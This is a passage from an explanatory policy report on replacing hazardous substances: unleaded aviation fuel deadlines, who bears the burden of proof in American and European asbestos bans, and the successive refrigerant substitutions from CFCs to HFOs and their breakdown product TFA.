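| Federal law on Alaska | Those for which the FAA authorizes it as a replacement for 100LL | A suitable standard, and wide commercial availability at airports throughout the state; the protection for 100LL ends six months after the FAA finds that a fuel qualifies |

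A fuel approved for everything except helicopters might pass the federal test for airports and still fail the Californian one.

The same law tells the FAA to help eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, but it does not ban the fuel on that date. A national ban needs a separate regulation. The FAA has had to prepare one since 2023, when the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft engines endangers public health. California has banned sales of the fuel from 1 January 2031. Colorado offers tax credits to aircraft owners and grants to airports that switch early.

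The FAA's plan of July 2026 divides the switch to unleaded fuel into four phases. The agency intends to finish approving and comparing the fuels by spring 2027, then allow until mid-to-late 2028 for users and suppliers to gain experience with them. The national changeover should follow by the end of 2030 and Alaska's by the end of 2032. The FAA will set the detailed schedule for these last two phases in a second version of the plan, due in late 2027. It expects to begin writing the regulation during the second phase.

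This leaves little time for the switch. The distribution system outside Alaska holds 9 to 18 months' supply of 100LL, so refiners would have to stop making it for those states between mid-2029 and early 2030 for the stock to run out in time. Producers may need more than two years to start making a new fuel at scale. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others*, points out that the plan also doesn't specify the unleaded production capacity, number of airports or geographic coverage needed before 100LL can be withdrawn. Without those thresholds, the dispute in California could recur nationally.

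### A hard problem or a soft deadline?

The technical problem was hard. The FAA has supported work on unleaded aviation fuel since the early 1990s. An industry research group evaluated 279 experimental fuels and ran engine tests on nearly 80 unleaded blends, but found none that could simply replace 100LL. The search continued for decades even though no ban was imminent, whereas DuPont gave up its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation receded.

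Still, companies were probably willing to spend less because there was no deadline. The market is tiny for the oil industry, and a refiner that invests in a new fuel cannot know when customers will have to stop buying the old one. Large refiners have told the FAA that they want the aviation industry to accept a fuel before they commit to it. Aircraft owners have little reason to pay for alterations until they know which fuel their airport will sell. A firm date would give everyone a reason to act at about the same time.

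The history of G100UL suggests that technical difficulty better explains the decades before 2021, while weak incentives seem to explain more of the time since. The FAA first approved the fuel in July 2021, before government and industry adopted their 2030 goal, so its developer did not need that deadline to make a fuel with enough octane. Disputes over data, standards, liability and storage have caused much of the delay since then, and a deadline could plausibly have shortened them. The damage to sealants, if the fuel caused it, is a technical failure that a deadline might only have spread to more aircraft.

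A deadline also has to be believable. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's deputy administrator, called the 2030 goal "aggressive" in July 2026 and said the agency would not enforce "an arbitrary date" without making sure that the replacement was safe, AVweb reported. AIN's *FAA Releases Plan for Smooth and Safe Transition to Unleaded Avgas* (2026) also notes that the date may move. The FAA could hardly promise to enforce the date regardless of safety, but this flexibility gives companies less reason to hurry, as car makers found when California promised to keep reviewing its electric-car mandate. The supply of lead may run out before the deadline. The United States has a single supplier of tetraethyl lead, which has said that it will eventually stop making the additive but has not committed to a date.

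The FAA could set firmer deadlines for steps that don't put pilots at risk, such as publishing specifications and testing whether the fuels mix. It is also considering a rule that would recognise only fuels with an industry consensus standard. The rule would give GAMI a strong reason to submit G100UL to the review it has so far declined, and the FAA thinks all three developers have time to obtain a standard before the national changeover ends.

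## Who must prove that asbestos substitutes are safer?

In the Californian fuel case, campaigners had the burden of proving that a substitute was good enough, and they lost because they could not. In disputes over asbestos, American judges placed this burden of proof on the government that wanted a ban, while European law has placed more of it on companies that want to keep using a hazardous substance. In 1991 a US court threw out an almost complete ban on asbestos, partly because the government had not weighed the dangers of the replacements. Ten years later the World Trade Organization (WTO) upheld a French asbestos ban on much less detailed evidence about the replacements.

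### One mineral, many jobs

Asbestos is a natural mineral made of fine fibres that resist fire and most solvents. People who breathe the dust can develop lung cancer, lung scarring or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. Manufacturers used asbestos for different properties in different products, so no single material could replace it in all of them.

| Product | What the asbestos did | Main replacements | Difficulty |
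|---|---|---|---|
| Brake linings | Withstood heat and friction | Linings made with other fibres | Older cars had brakes designed around asbestos |
| Cement pipe | Gave strength and resisted corrosion | PVC or ductile iron pipe | Making either can expose people to carcinogens |
| Gaskets | Sealed joints in engines and chemical plants | Gaskets made with other materials | Some reportedly wear out sooner |
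| Chlorine production | Kept the chlorine apart from the caustic soda | Asbestos-free diaphragms, or membranes | Companies must convert the plant |

Chlorine plants pass an electric current through salt water, which yields chlorine at one electrode and caustic soda at the other. A porous asbestos sheet, called the diaphragm, lets the salt water through but keeps the products from mixing, and it withstands contact with both.

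### The ban of 1989

The EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979, under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. It set the dates partly according to when it expected adequate substitutes to be available. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives by 2000, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. If a substitute was not available in time, a company could ask for a waiver, but it had to convince the agency that it needed one.

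Asbestos companies sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the rule down. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Smith (1991) based the decision on a phrase in the Act that told the EPA to control unreasonable risks "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed seven kinds of requirement, including warning labels, disposal rules and a total ban. Smith read the list as a ranking by burden, with a total ban as the most burdensome. The EPA had compared a ban only with the rules already in force. Smith ruled that it should have started with the least burdensome measure and shown that each option short of a ban would fail.

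The EPA had also banned some products that had no substitute, arguing that the ban would prompt companies to develop substitutes and that the waiver would protect users if none appeared. Smith agreed that a ban "can lead to great innovation", but held that the agency needed a stronger case when no substitute existed. In his view, the waiver did not make up for a weaker case, because it moved the burden of proof to the company.

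Where substitutes did exist, the EPA had declined to weigh their dangers. It argued that regulators should not delay action on a serious, well-known hazard until they had measured the risk of everything that might replace it. Smith answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a substitute causes it. He required the EPA to compare a likely replacement with asbestos once somebody produced credible evidence that the replacement was toxic or worked less safely, but he did not require it to seek out and test every substitute.

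For brakes, that evidence came from a study the EPA itself had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It found that many substitutes would not be available soon, especially as replacement parts for older cars, and that they might or might not be safe. One of the study's authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any health benefit. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes, and Smith indicated that he might have upheld a ban on asbestos in those if the EPA had first considered milder rules.

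The EPA conceded that making PVC might carry as high a cancer risk for each person exposed as making asbestos-cement pipe. It also accepted that iron pipe might cause a similar number of cancers, but called that estimate too high without giving figures of its own.

### Was the court's demand reasonable?

To try again, the EPA would have had to calculate, for each product:

1. the cost of each milder measure and the risk that would remain under it;
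2. the benefit of a ban compared with a workplace that already used the best available controls;
3. deaths from the likely substitutes, wherever someone had produced credible evidence of harm;
4. lives saved over a period much longer than 13 years, discounted from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure.

The third demand was sound for brakes. The EPA expected the ban on asbestos brakes and similar parts to save about 102 lives in 13 years, or roughly eight a year. About 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so the new linings would have cancelled the benefit if they had raised that number by even 0.02 per cent. Accident records could not have revealed so small a change, because the total varies by far more than that from year to year. The EPA could have had engineers measure stopping distances on common older cars, but it chose to rely on another agency to regulate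 brakes later.

The EPA's case for banning asbestos pipe was weak even by the agency's own figures. The pipe ban accounted for about 28 per cent of the rule's cost and about 2 per cent of the lives saved, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Smith complained that the agency had stopped counting benefits in 2000, long before many of the cancers would appear. But if a longer period had tripled the lives saved and added nothing to the cost, each life saved would still have cost at least $14 million.

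Smith's own comparison of pipes is flawed. He compared an estimate of up to 20 deaths a year from PVC plants with the fraction of a life a year that a ban on asbestos pipe would save. The estimate covered PVC plants in general, but the ban would have increased PVC production only by the amount needed to replace asbestos pipe. He also wrote that swallowing vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, could cause up to 260 deaths in 13 years. Since 260 is 20 times 13, he may have counted the same estimate twice.

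The wording of the Act supported the first demand, but Smith made it harder to meet by telling the EPA to assume that the government would make reasonable efforts to enforce workplace rules. The agency believed that building contractors seldom followed these rules. If it could not count the deaths that poor compliance would cause, milder measures would seem more effective than they would be in practice.

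So the EPA deserved to lose on pipe and needed to do more work on brakes. But the court vacated nearly the whole rule, including the ban on asbestos in new cars' brakes, which Smith found reasonable apart from the missing study of milder rules. The court left in place only a ban on new uses and on products that nobody was making when the EPA issued the rule.

The EPA never redid the calculations. According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the Act a dead letter because the agency did not try again to prohibit a chemical under it after losing the case. Asbestos use fell anyway, and by 2024 Americans consumed less than 0.1 per cent as much raw asbestos as at the peak in the early 1970s. Lawsuits by sick workers probably contributed a good deal to the decline. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) traces modern lawsuits of this kind to a 1973 decision by the same appeals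 court.

### The 2016 amendment

Congress amended the Act in 2016. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that the amendment removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. If the agency finds the risk unreasonable, it must regulate the chemical until the risk no longer is.

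The EPA now considers substitutes at a later step, when it considers a ban and when it sets the transition period. It must consider "to the extent practicable" whether feasible alternatives that benefit health or the environment will be reasonably available once the ban takes effect, but it does not have to prove that they will be. In 1991 the EPA had trouble defending bans on products that had no substitute at the time. The amended Act lets it count a substitute that it expects to be ready by the deadline. The agency can also grant temporary exemptions for critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative.

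### The chrysotile rule of 2024

The EPA used these powers in March 2024 to ban the remaining known uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind still used commercially in the United States. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) lists brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms in eight chlorine plants. Asbestos brakes were easy to replace by then, because garages were fitting perhaps 1,800 imported sets a year, 0.002 per cent of the replacement market, and an asbestos-free brake cost about $5 more.

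The chlorine plants were harder to deal with because they held about a third of the country's capacity to make chlorine, and converting them would cost their three owners $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. The EPA's final rule banned imports of asbestos for the plants immediately, but gave them much longer to convert than the two years the agency had proposed in 2022. Six of the eight plants must convert within five years and the other two later, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *FAQs and Quotes on EPA Part 1 Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*. A company converting several plants to membranes has until 2032 to convert the second and 2036 to convert the third. Rodgers (2026) reports in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge* that campaigners objected to this 12-year limit.

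The rule would have had trouble passing the 1991 test. The EPA valued the cancers avoided at only about $6,000 a year, because so few people still worked with asbestos, while asbestos-free brakes alone would cost about $300,000 a year. The agency expected chlorine companies to switch to membranes eventually even without a ban, so it estimated that the ban would cost them at most $7 million a year, or $43 million if it discounted future costs and savings more steeply. It also expected cleaner air worth millions of dollars a year, since membranes use less electricity, and it could not put a figure on some of the health benefits.

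Both substitutes, membranes and asbestos-free diaphragms, contain fluorinated plastics, which belong to the PFAS family of long-lasting chemicals. Under the old Act, a chlorine producer with credible evidence that these plastics were harmful could have demanded a formal comparison with asbestos.

### Reconsideration and lawsuits

In June 2025, the Trump administration's EPA told the Fifth Circuit that parts of the ban might go further than necessary and that it would reconsider them. Rewriting the rule would have taken about 30 months. After an outcry from opponents of asbestos, the agency dropped the plan on 7 July and said it would defend the ban, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that the agency would consider issuing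 guidance instead.

Chemical industry groups were still suing to overturn the parts of the rule that affected them, and a union and several health groups were suing to make it stricter. In May 2026 the industry groups stopped disputing the EPA's risk estimate but continued to argue that the ban went too far. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, held that none of the challengers had met their burden of proving standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. The industry groups had addressed standing in two sentences of their opening brief and had not named any member that the ban would harm.

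At the end of 2026, the ban is in force, but no court has decided whether the EPA justified it. In September, another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* calls this the first time a federal court had interpreted the substance of the amended provisions. The judges held that the EPA had to fit each restriction to the risk of a particular use, and Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports that they faulted the agency for ignoring the protective equipment that workers wear. The EPA had assessed chrysotile use by use, so the first objection might not have applied to its asbestos rule. The second resembles Smith's complaint that the agency had not considered what better workplace controls could achieve, so Congress may have eased the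 EPA's burden of proof in 2016 less than it appeared to.

### France, Canada and the WTO

France banned asbestos from January 1997. Its decree allowed temporary exceptions for chrysotile only where no available substitute was both technically safe for the job and, according to current scientific knowledge, less risky for workers. Companies that wanted to use an exception had to file evidence that they qualified.

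Canada, then a major exporter of chrysotile, complained to the WTO. It argued that "controlled use", with measures such as dust extraction and protective equipment, would make chrysotile safe enough. It also argued that scientists knew too little about the substitutes, which included cellulose, glass and polyvinyl alcohol fibres. A WTO panel rejected the complaint in 2000, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in March 2001.

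The European side had to show that the ban was necessary, as must any government that restricts trade on health grounds. But the WTO judges held that it did not have to quantify the risk. France could also choose its own level of protection, and it had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease. Controlled use would leave some risk, and the panel doubted that it could work for builders, repairers and people doing DIY. The Appellate Body thought it legitimate to stop a very risky product while allowing a less risky substitute. Scientific experts had advised the panel that the substitute fibres were less dangerous than chrysotile, and this general comparison was enough.

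Smith had told the EPA to accept some remaining risk and to assume reasonable enforcement. The WTO judges let France aim for no further risk and consider how people behave on building sites. The difference comes partly from the law each court applied. The WTO judges were deciding whether trade rules allowed France to ban asbestos, which is an easier test to meet than Smith's test of whether a ban was the mildest adequate measure.

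In 1999 the European Union extended the ban to all its members, with a deadline of 2005. Existing chlorine plants could keep their asbestos diaphragms, and the last exemptions ran until mid-2025, only four years before most of the American plants must convert. The European approach was also slow where a substitute required rebuilding a factory.

### Making the applicant prove it

The EU shifted the burden further in its general chemicals law of 2006, known as REACH. Asbestos falls under the law's ordinary restrictions, which the authorities still have to justify. But after a set date, a company needs an authorisation to use any chemical on a special list, which includes many carcinogens. If the chemical has no known safe level of exposure, the applicant must show that the benefits of its use outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. An alternative is suitable only if it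 would reduce the overall risk and is technically and economically feasible.

In 2016 the European Commission authorised a company to keep selling lead chromate pigments for certain paints. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision. It held that an applicant has not met its burden of proof if real doubt remains about whether alternatives are available. But a company that applies in time may keep selling until it gets a decision, so by the ruling the pigments had stayed on sale for nearly four years past the original deadline.

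### One untested substitute under two rules

Suppose a gasket fibre, A, causes 10 deaths a year. A substitute, B, works just as well, but the only evidence on its toxicity is one worrying animal study. Experts think there is an 80 per cent chance that B would cause 2 deaths a year and a 20 per cent chance that it would cause 15. A study to settle the question would take five years.

Under the 1991 ruling, the maker of A submits the animal study. Because the study is credible evidence, the EPA must then show that a ban would still be reasonable, and a court may dismiss the agency's best guess as speculation, so A stays on sale until the study is finished. Under the REACH rule, the maker of A must show that B is unsuitable. One animal study leaves real doubt about that, so the application fails and users switch to B.

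| Deaths over five years | If B is milder (80%) | If B is worse (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays in use (1991 ruling) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Users switch to B (REACH) | 10 | 75 | 23 |

The REACH rule does better on average, although there is a one in five chance that it leads to 25 more deaths. Keeping A in use would be better only if the chance that B is worse were above about 62 per cent. The amended American Act could lead to either result, since the EPA would have to consider the animal study but could still impose the ban if it explained why.

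This assumes somebody runs the study. Under the 1991 ruling, the maker of A has no reason to pay for it, because doubt about B keeps A on the market. If neither the government nor the maker of B pays, A goes on killing 10 people a year indefinitely. Under REACH, the maker of A has a strong reason to investigate B, since proof that B is worse would help keep A on the market. The maker of B would rather not find out whether its product is worse.

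The case for the American burden of proof is strongest when a switch is hard to reverse. A ban can move a whole industry to one replacement within a few years, and companies that have rebuilt their factories around it will resist changing again. A few years of testing is worth the delay if it keeps an industry from committing to a harmful replacement, especially when the replacement is closely related to the original, as BPS is to BPA. The EPA's refusal in 1989 even to compare the risks was hard to defend.

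The case for the European burden is that there is nearly always more data on an old hazard than on a new substitute. Doctors had studied asbestos for most of a century because it had made so many people ill, and no recent fibre could have a record that long. If regulators must know as much about the replacement as about the original, they will favour whatever has been on the market longest, and a company can keep its product on sale by raising one doubt after another. Smith said that the EPA could disregard evidence offered only to cause delay, but an agency that did so would have had to defend its judgement before the same court.

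Governments could instead divide the burden of proof. The maker of a substitute could pay for a fixed set of toxicity tests before a ban takes effect. Once the ban began, anyone who wanted to keep using the old material would have to show that the substitute was worse. The EPA's 1989 waiver already placed that burden on users, but it didn't require makers to test their substitutes first. Without test results, the agency could offer the court little more than its own opinion that the substitutes were safer.

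## What if the substitute causes a new harm?

Regrettable substitution happens when a hazard is replaced with something that proves harmful in another way. Coolants are the usual example because it has happened to them more than once. Companies tested the leading CFC substitutes for toxicity to people, but most of the later problems came from how much the gases warmed the climate and what they broke down into after release.

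### From sulphur dioxide to HFOs

CFCs replaced toxic and flammable gases, HCFCs and HFCs replaced CFCs, and hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are now replacing HFCs. HFOs resemble HFCs but have a double bond between two of their carbon atoms, which makes most of them break down in the air within days or weeks rather than years. Manufacturers have also gone back to "natural" refrigerants, such as hydrocarbons and the ammonia and carbon dioxide that cooled food in the nineteenth century.

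Two measures help compare these gases. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is how much ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Global warming potential (GWP) is how much heat a kilogram of a gas traps over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

| Type | Example | ODP | GWP | Flammability | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gas | Sulphur dioxide | 0 | Negligible | None | Toxic |
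| CFC | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 | None | Destroys ozone |
| HCFC | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | None | Destroys some ozone, warms the climate |
| HFC | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | None | Warms the climate |
| HFO | HFO-1234yf | 0 | About 4 | Mild | Forms a persistent acid |
| Natural | Ammonia | 0 | 0 | Mild | Toxic |
| Natural | Carbon dioxide | 0 | 1 | None | Needs high-pressure equipment |
| Natural | Isobutane | 0 | About 3 | High | Can ignite if it leaks |

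The figures for the CFC, HCFC and HFC are from the Montreal Protocol. Newer estimates differ a little, but the order is the same. Neither measure covers toxicity, fire risk or the substances a gas leaves behind, so a coolant can score well on both and still be a poor choice.

### The warnings of 1987 to 1989

DuPont told a congressional subcommittee in January 1987 that it had ruled out three CFC alternatives because they were too toxic. One of them, HCFC-133a, had caused tumours in rats. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a review by Congress's audit office of how the EPA assessed CFC substitutes, describes a growing tension between eliminating CFCs quickly and making sure their replacements were safe. More than a dozen companies had agreed to share the cost of testing HFC-134a and HCFC-123, and expected the tests to take five to seven years.

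American law did not require them to wait for the results. A company had to notify the EPA before it made a "new" chemical, but a chemical counted as new only if it was missing from an inventory of more than 62,000 substances. HFC-134a was on the inventory even though nobody was yet making it commercially, so anyone could sell it in any quantity without a safety review. The EPA preferred to ask for test data rather than demand it. When it asked seven producers in December 1987, two did not reply.

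GAO recommended that the EPA use its legal powers to obtain unpublished safety studies and to require notice before a company put an existing chemical to a significant new use. The EPA had also listed about two dozen other chemicals that could technically replace CFCs, including benzene, chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, which itself destroys ozone. Officials said they had drawn up the list to estimate costs, not to recommend substitutes. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to review substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals and to prohibit any that posed more risk than other available options.

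Diplomats raised the environmental risks at about the same time. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP told a treaty meeting in Nairobi in August 1989 that governments should place "careful limits on the substitutes" so they would not add significantly to ozone loss or global warming. In his formal proposal, which was much weaker, he asked countries only to report how much HCFC and HFC they produced and traded, according to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the meeting. Several delegations wanted to allow chemicals with an ODP above 0.01 only in critical uses, which would have restricted HCFC-22 but not HFC-134a. Another delegation suggested that developing countries skip the "intermediate bridge technologies" that richer countries would probably have to replace.

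Governments had a fair idea of the main faults of HCFCs and HFCs when they accepted them as replacements for CFCs. Nobody suspected that CFCs harmed ozone until more than 40 years after their invention. If "regrettable substitution" means an unpleasant surprise, the term describes CFCs better than the gases that replaced them.

### Were HCFCs and HFCs still worth adopting?

The substitutes were far better than continuing to use CFCs. The EPA projected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause 178 million extra cases of skin cancer among white Americans born by 2075, compared with about 5 million if countries halved CFC production and froze production of halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals. The first figure is probably too high, because it assumes that CFC production would have kept growing until 2050 despite the mounting damage, but it is more than 30 times the second.

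HCFCs still put chlorine into the stratosphere, and the experts at Nairobi calculated their effect. The atmosphere then held about 3 parts of chlorine per billion. Under the 1987 treaty alone, this would rise to about 8 by 2050. If countries phased out CFCs and two ozone-depleting solvents, and HCFCs took over half of the old CFC market, it would rise to only about 3.5. So countries could use HCFCs heavily and still prevent most of the increase.

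The substitutes also warmed the climate less. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes about 13 per cent as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-12.

Hydrocarbons were also an alternative to HFC-134a. In 1993 the German manufacturer Foron, working with Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that used them, and other European companies soon followed. The EPA did not allow isobutane, a hydrocarbon, in new household refrigerators until 2011. In hindsight, HFC-134a looks like an unnecessary step between CFCs and hydrocarbons in American household refrigerators.

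In 1989, however, no such refrigerator was on the market, and waiting for one would have meant more years of CFC emissions. The Nairobi experts estimated that each further year of emissions at the current rate would delay the fall of chlorine below 2 parts per billion, roughly the level at which the Antarctic ozone hole had appeared, by about five years. A two-year delay across all uses would therefore have set recovery back by about a decade. Chlorine from HCFCs declines fairly quickly once emissions stop, so a mistake with HCFCs was easier to undo than more years of CFCs.

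This is a good argument for adopting the substitutes but not for keeping them indefinitely. Governments brought HCFCs under the treaty in 1992 and sped up their phase-out in 2007. Andersen and colleagues say the climate benefits justified the faster phase-out. HFCs had no limit under the treaty until 2016, 27 years after Tolba's warning.

### The Kigali Amendment

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and governments adopted them in an amendment agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The amendment divides countries into four groups.

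| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
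| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes an allowance for HCFCs, since many countries were still replacing them with HFCs. A drawback of the late baselines was that a developing country could raise its future limits by using more HFCs during its baseline years.

The amendment is a phase-down because some uses, such as asthma inhalers and the servicing of old machines, still lacked a proven replacement. It also limits HFCs by their warming effect rather than their weight. A tonne of HFC-404A, a supermarket coolant, counts as 3,922 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while a tonne of HFC-32, another coolant, counts as 675. An 80 per cent cut from one tonne of HFC-404A leaves an allowance of 784 tonnes, enough for 1.16 tonnes of HFC-32. A country could therefore meet its final limit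 while using more HFC by weight than before. HFOs do not count towards the limit.

The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) cites a scientific assessment that full compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. This estimate is relative to a future in which HFC use grows unchecked, so it depends on how fast demand for cooling would have risen. More efficient cooling equipment could roughly double the benefit, and manufacturers often have to redesign their equipment for a new coolant anyway.

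By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, including the United States, China and India, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not, although they belong to the group with the most generous schedule. Parties meeting in Kigali that month agreed on $695 million for developing countries for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Atmospheric measurements also don't match the emissions countries report of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22.

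### Who gained from HFOs?

A 2006 EU directive had already banned coolants with a GWP above 150 in new car models from 2011 and in all new cars from 2017. When it passed, the main candidates to replace them were carbon dioxide and HFC-152a. DuPont and the American company Honeywell then developed HFO-1234yf, which needed fewer changes to existing designs. In this case, the restriction came before the substitute that most car makers chose.

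By 2016 HFO-1234yf was at stage three in cars, with millions of cars on the road using it. Other uses were further behind. *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a 2013 presentation by McFarland, lists DuPont's replacements for HFCs. Most of the company's blends for home air conditioners and supermarket freezers still had development codes instead of brand names. They were at stage two then, and somewhere between two and three when governments met in Kigali. Negotiators there had better substitutes than negotiators had in 1987, though not for every use.

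DuPont and Honeywell held important patents on HFO-1234yf and stood to gain from a limit on HFCs. McFarland, DuPont's environmental manager, said the company supported an amendment because the science was compelling and because it would bring consistent national rules and a predictable timetable. He also co-wrote the 2009 paper on projected HFC emissions that Andersen and colleagues credit with motivating the Kigali Amendment. This was a clear conflict of interest, but other scientists have since confirmed the paper's findings. His presentation also listed carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons, which DuPont's patents did not cover.

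The patents had more influence on which substitute manufacturers chose than on whether governments limited HFCs. In 2014 the European Commission accused Honeywell and DuPont of limiting the supply and development of HFO-1234yf through their joint arrangements. Both companies denied the accusation. Daimler had reported in 2012 that the gas caught fire in a simulated crash, and it later offered carbon dioxide systems in some Mercedes models. Those systems worked, but they needed new high-pressure parts, and most manufacturers preferred to pay more for HFO-1234yf.

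### Trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which washes out of the air in rain. Nothing in nature breaks TFA down at a useful rate, and ordinary water treatment does not remove it. A minority of HFC-134a molecules also form TFA, though chemists are unsure what share. Some pesticides and anaesthetics are sources too.

A team led by Lucy Hart at Lancaster University estimated that CFC replacements and anaesthetics deposited about 335,500 tonnes of TFA between 2000 and 2022. That amount would average about 30 nanograms a litre if spread evenly through all the rain and snow that fell in those years. Antena 3's *O ploaie chimică invizibilă cade peste planetă* reports that the team checked its model against Arctic ice and rainwater, and expects yearly production from these sources to peak between 2025 and 2100.

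TFA does not fall evenly, however, because HFOs break down close to where people release them. Technology Networks' *"Climate-Friendly" Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe* describes a University of Bristol study that modelled two car coolants, HFC-134a and the newer HFO-1234yf. The world still emits about 22 times as much HFC-134a, yet HFO-1234yf may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA. In parts of Europe, it may deposit 3.6 times as much TFA as the older gas. If the three-quarters estimate is right, replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf kilogram for kilogram would raise their combined TFA about tenfold. That estimate assumes that HFC-134a produces very little TFA, so the true increase could be considerably smaller.

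TFA levels in drinking water can be much higher than in average rain. Pouliquen reports in *Polluants éternels* that the French consumer magazine Que Choisir found 13,000 nanograms a litre in tap water from Moussac, in southern France. Moussac is near a factory that used to make TFA, so coolants probably contributed little to that sample. But France's food and health safety agency has found TFA almost everywhere in the country's drinking water.

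Government agencies disagree about whether these amounts are dangerous. In 2020 Germany's environment agency set a health-based guidance value of 60,000 nanograms a litre, and the Dutch public health institute later proposed 2,200. The concentration in the Moussac sample is less than a quarter of the German value and about six times the Dutch one.

In June 2026 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, based on evidence that laboratory animals exposed to it in the womb had skeletal and eye malformations and effects on the thyroid and immune system. The European Commission has not yet decided on the classification. Erkul Dayanc notes in *EU chemicals agency warns widely used 'forever chemical' may pose greater health risks* (2026) that people had long considered TFA less harmful than related chemicals.

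An industry coalition, the Sustainable PFAS Action Network, responded in November with a paper by its refrigerant group. The paper concluded that TFA has low toxicity and "is not expected to pose a significant risk" under realistic conditions, according to The Legal 500's *SPAN White Paper Examines Current Science On TFA, Offers Policy Implications* (2026). The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion does not contradict ECHA's, because the group judged TFA's effects at the doses people now get, while ECHA's committee judged what effects it can have at some dose.

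The more important disagreement is about the future. The average concentration of TFA in rain today is far below even the Dutch value, and would probably stay below it after a tenfold rise. But TFA builds up in groundwater and plants, and nobody has a practical way to remove it. Governments could correct a mistake with HCFCs by stopping production and waiting a few decades, but that would not work for TFA. This is a good reason to limit TFA before the evidence of harm is complete, at least where another coolant works.

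### Are HFOs "forever chemicals"?

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are long-lasting chemicals that are also found in some asbestos substitutes. Whether HFOs count as PFAS depends on the definition. The OECD's broad definition covers almost any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a certain kind, which includes TFA, HFO-1234yf and HFC-134a, but not HFC-32. The EPA's chemicals office uses a narrower definition that excludes TFA and HFO-1234yf, while Maine and Minnesota use broad definitions in their laws.

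The European Union's 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases goes further than Kigali and phases out HFCs completely by 2050. A separate proposal to restrict PFAS in general could also rule out HFOs. Deutschlandfunk's *TFA* (2026) reports that ECHA backed a wide ban with exemptions in March 2026, but that the German government opposes a general ban, partly because alternatives are lacking. Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026) describes an industry-sponsored study that recommends reducing leaks and recycling old coolant instead. Better recovery would cut TFA from any coolant that forms it, though it cannot catch all the gas that escapes from millions of cars.

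A 2020 US law cuts HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, in line with the Kigali Amendment. In 2023 the EPA added limits on the global warming potential of HFCs used in new equipment. In 2025 it proposed relaxing some of those limits and giving supermarkets and other users more time to comply.

A European ban on fluorinated coolants would make little difference to kitchen refrigerators, most of which already use isobutane. Replacing the coolants in large air conditioners inside occupied buildings would be harder, because a propane leak could cause a fire and an ammonia leak could poison people.

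## How can a hazard be banned when only some uses have substitutes?

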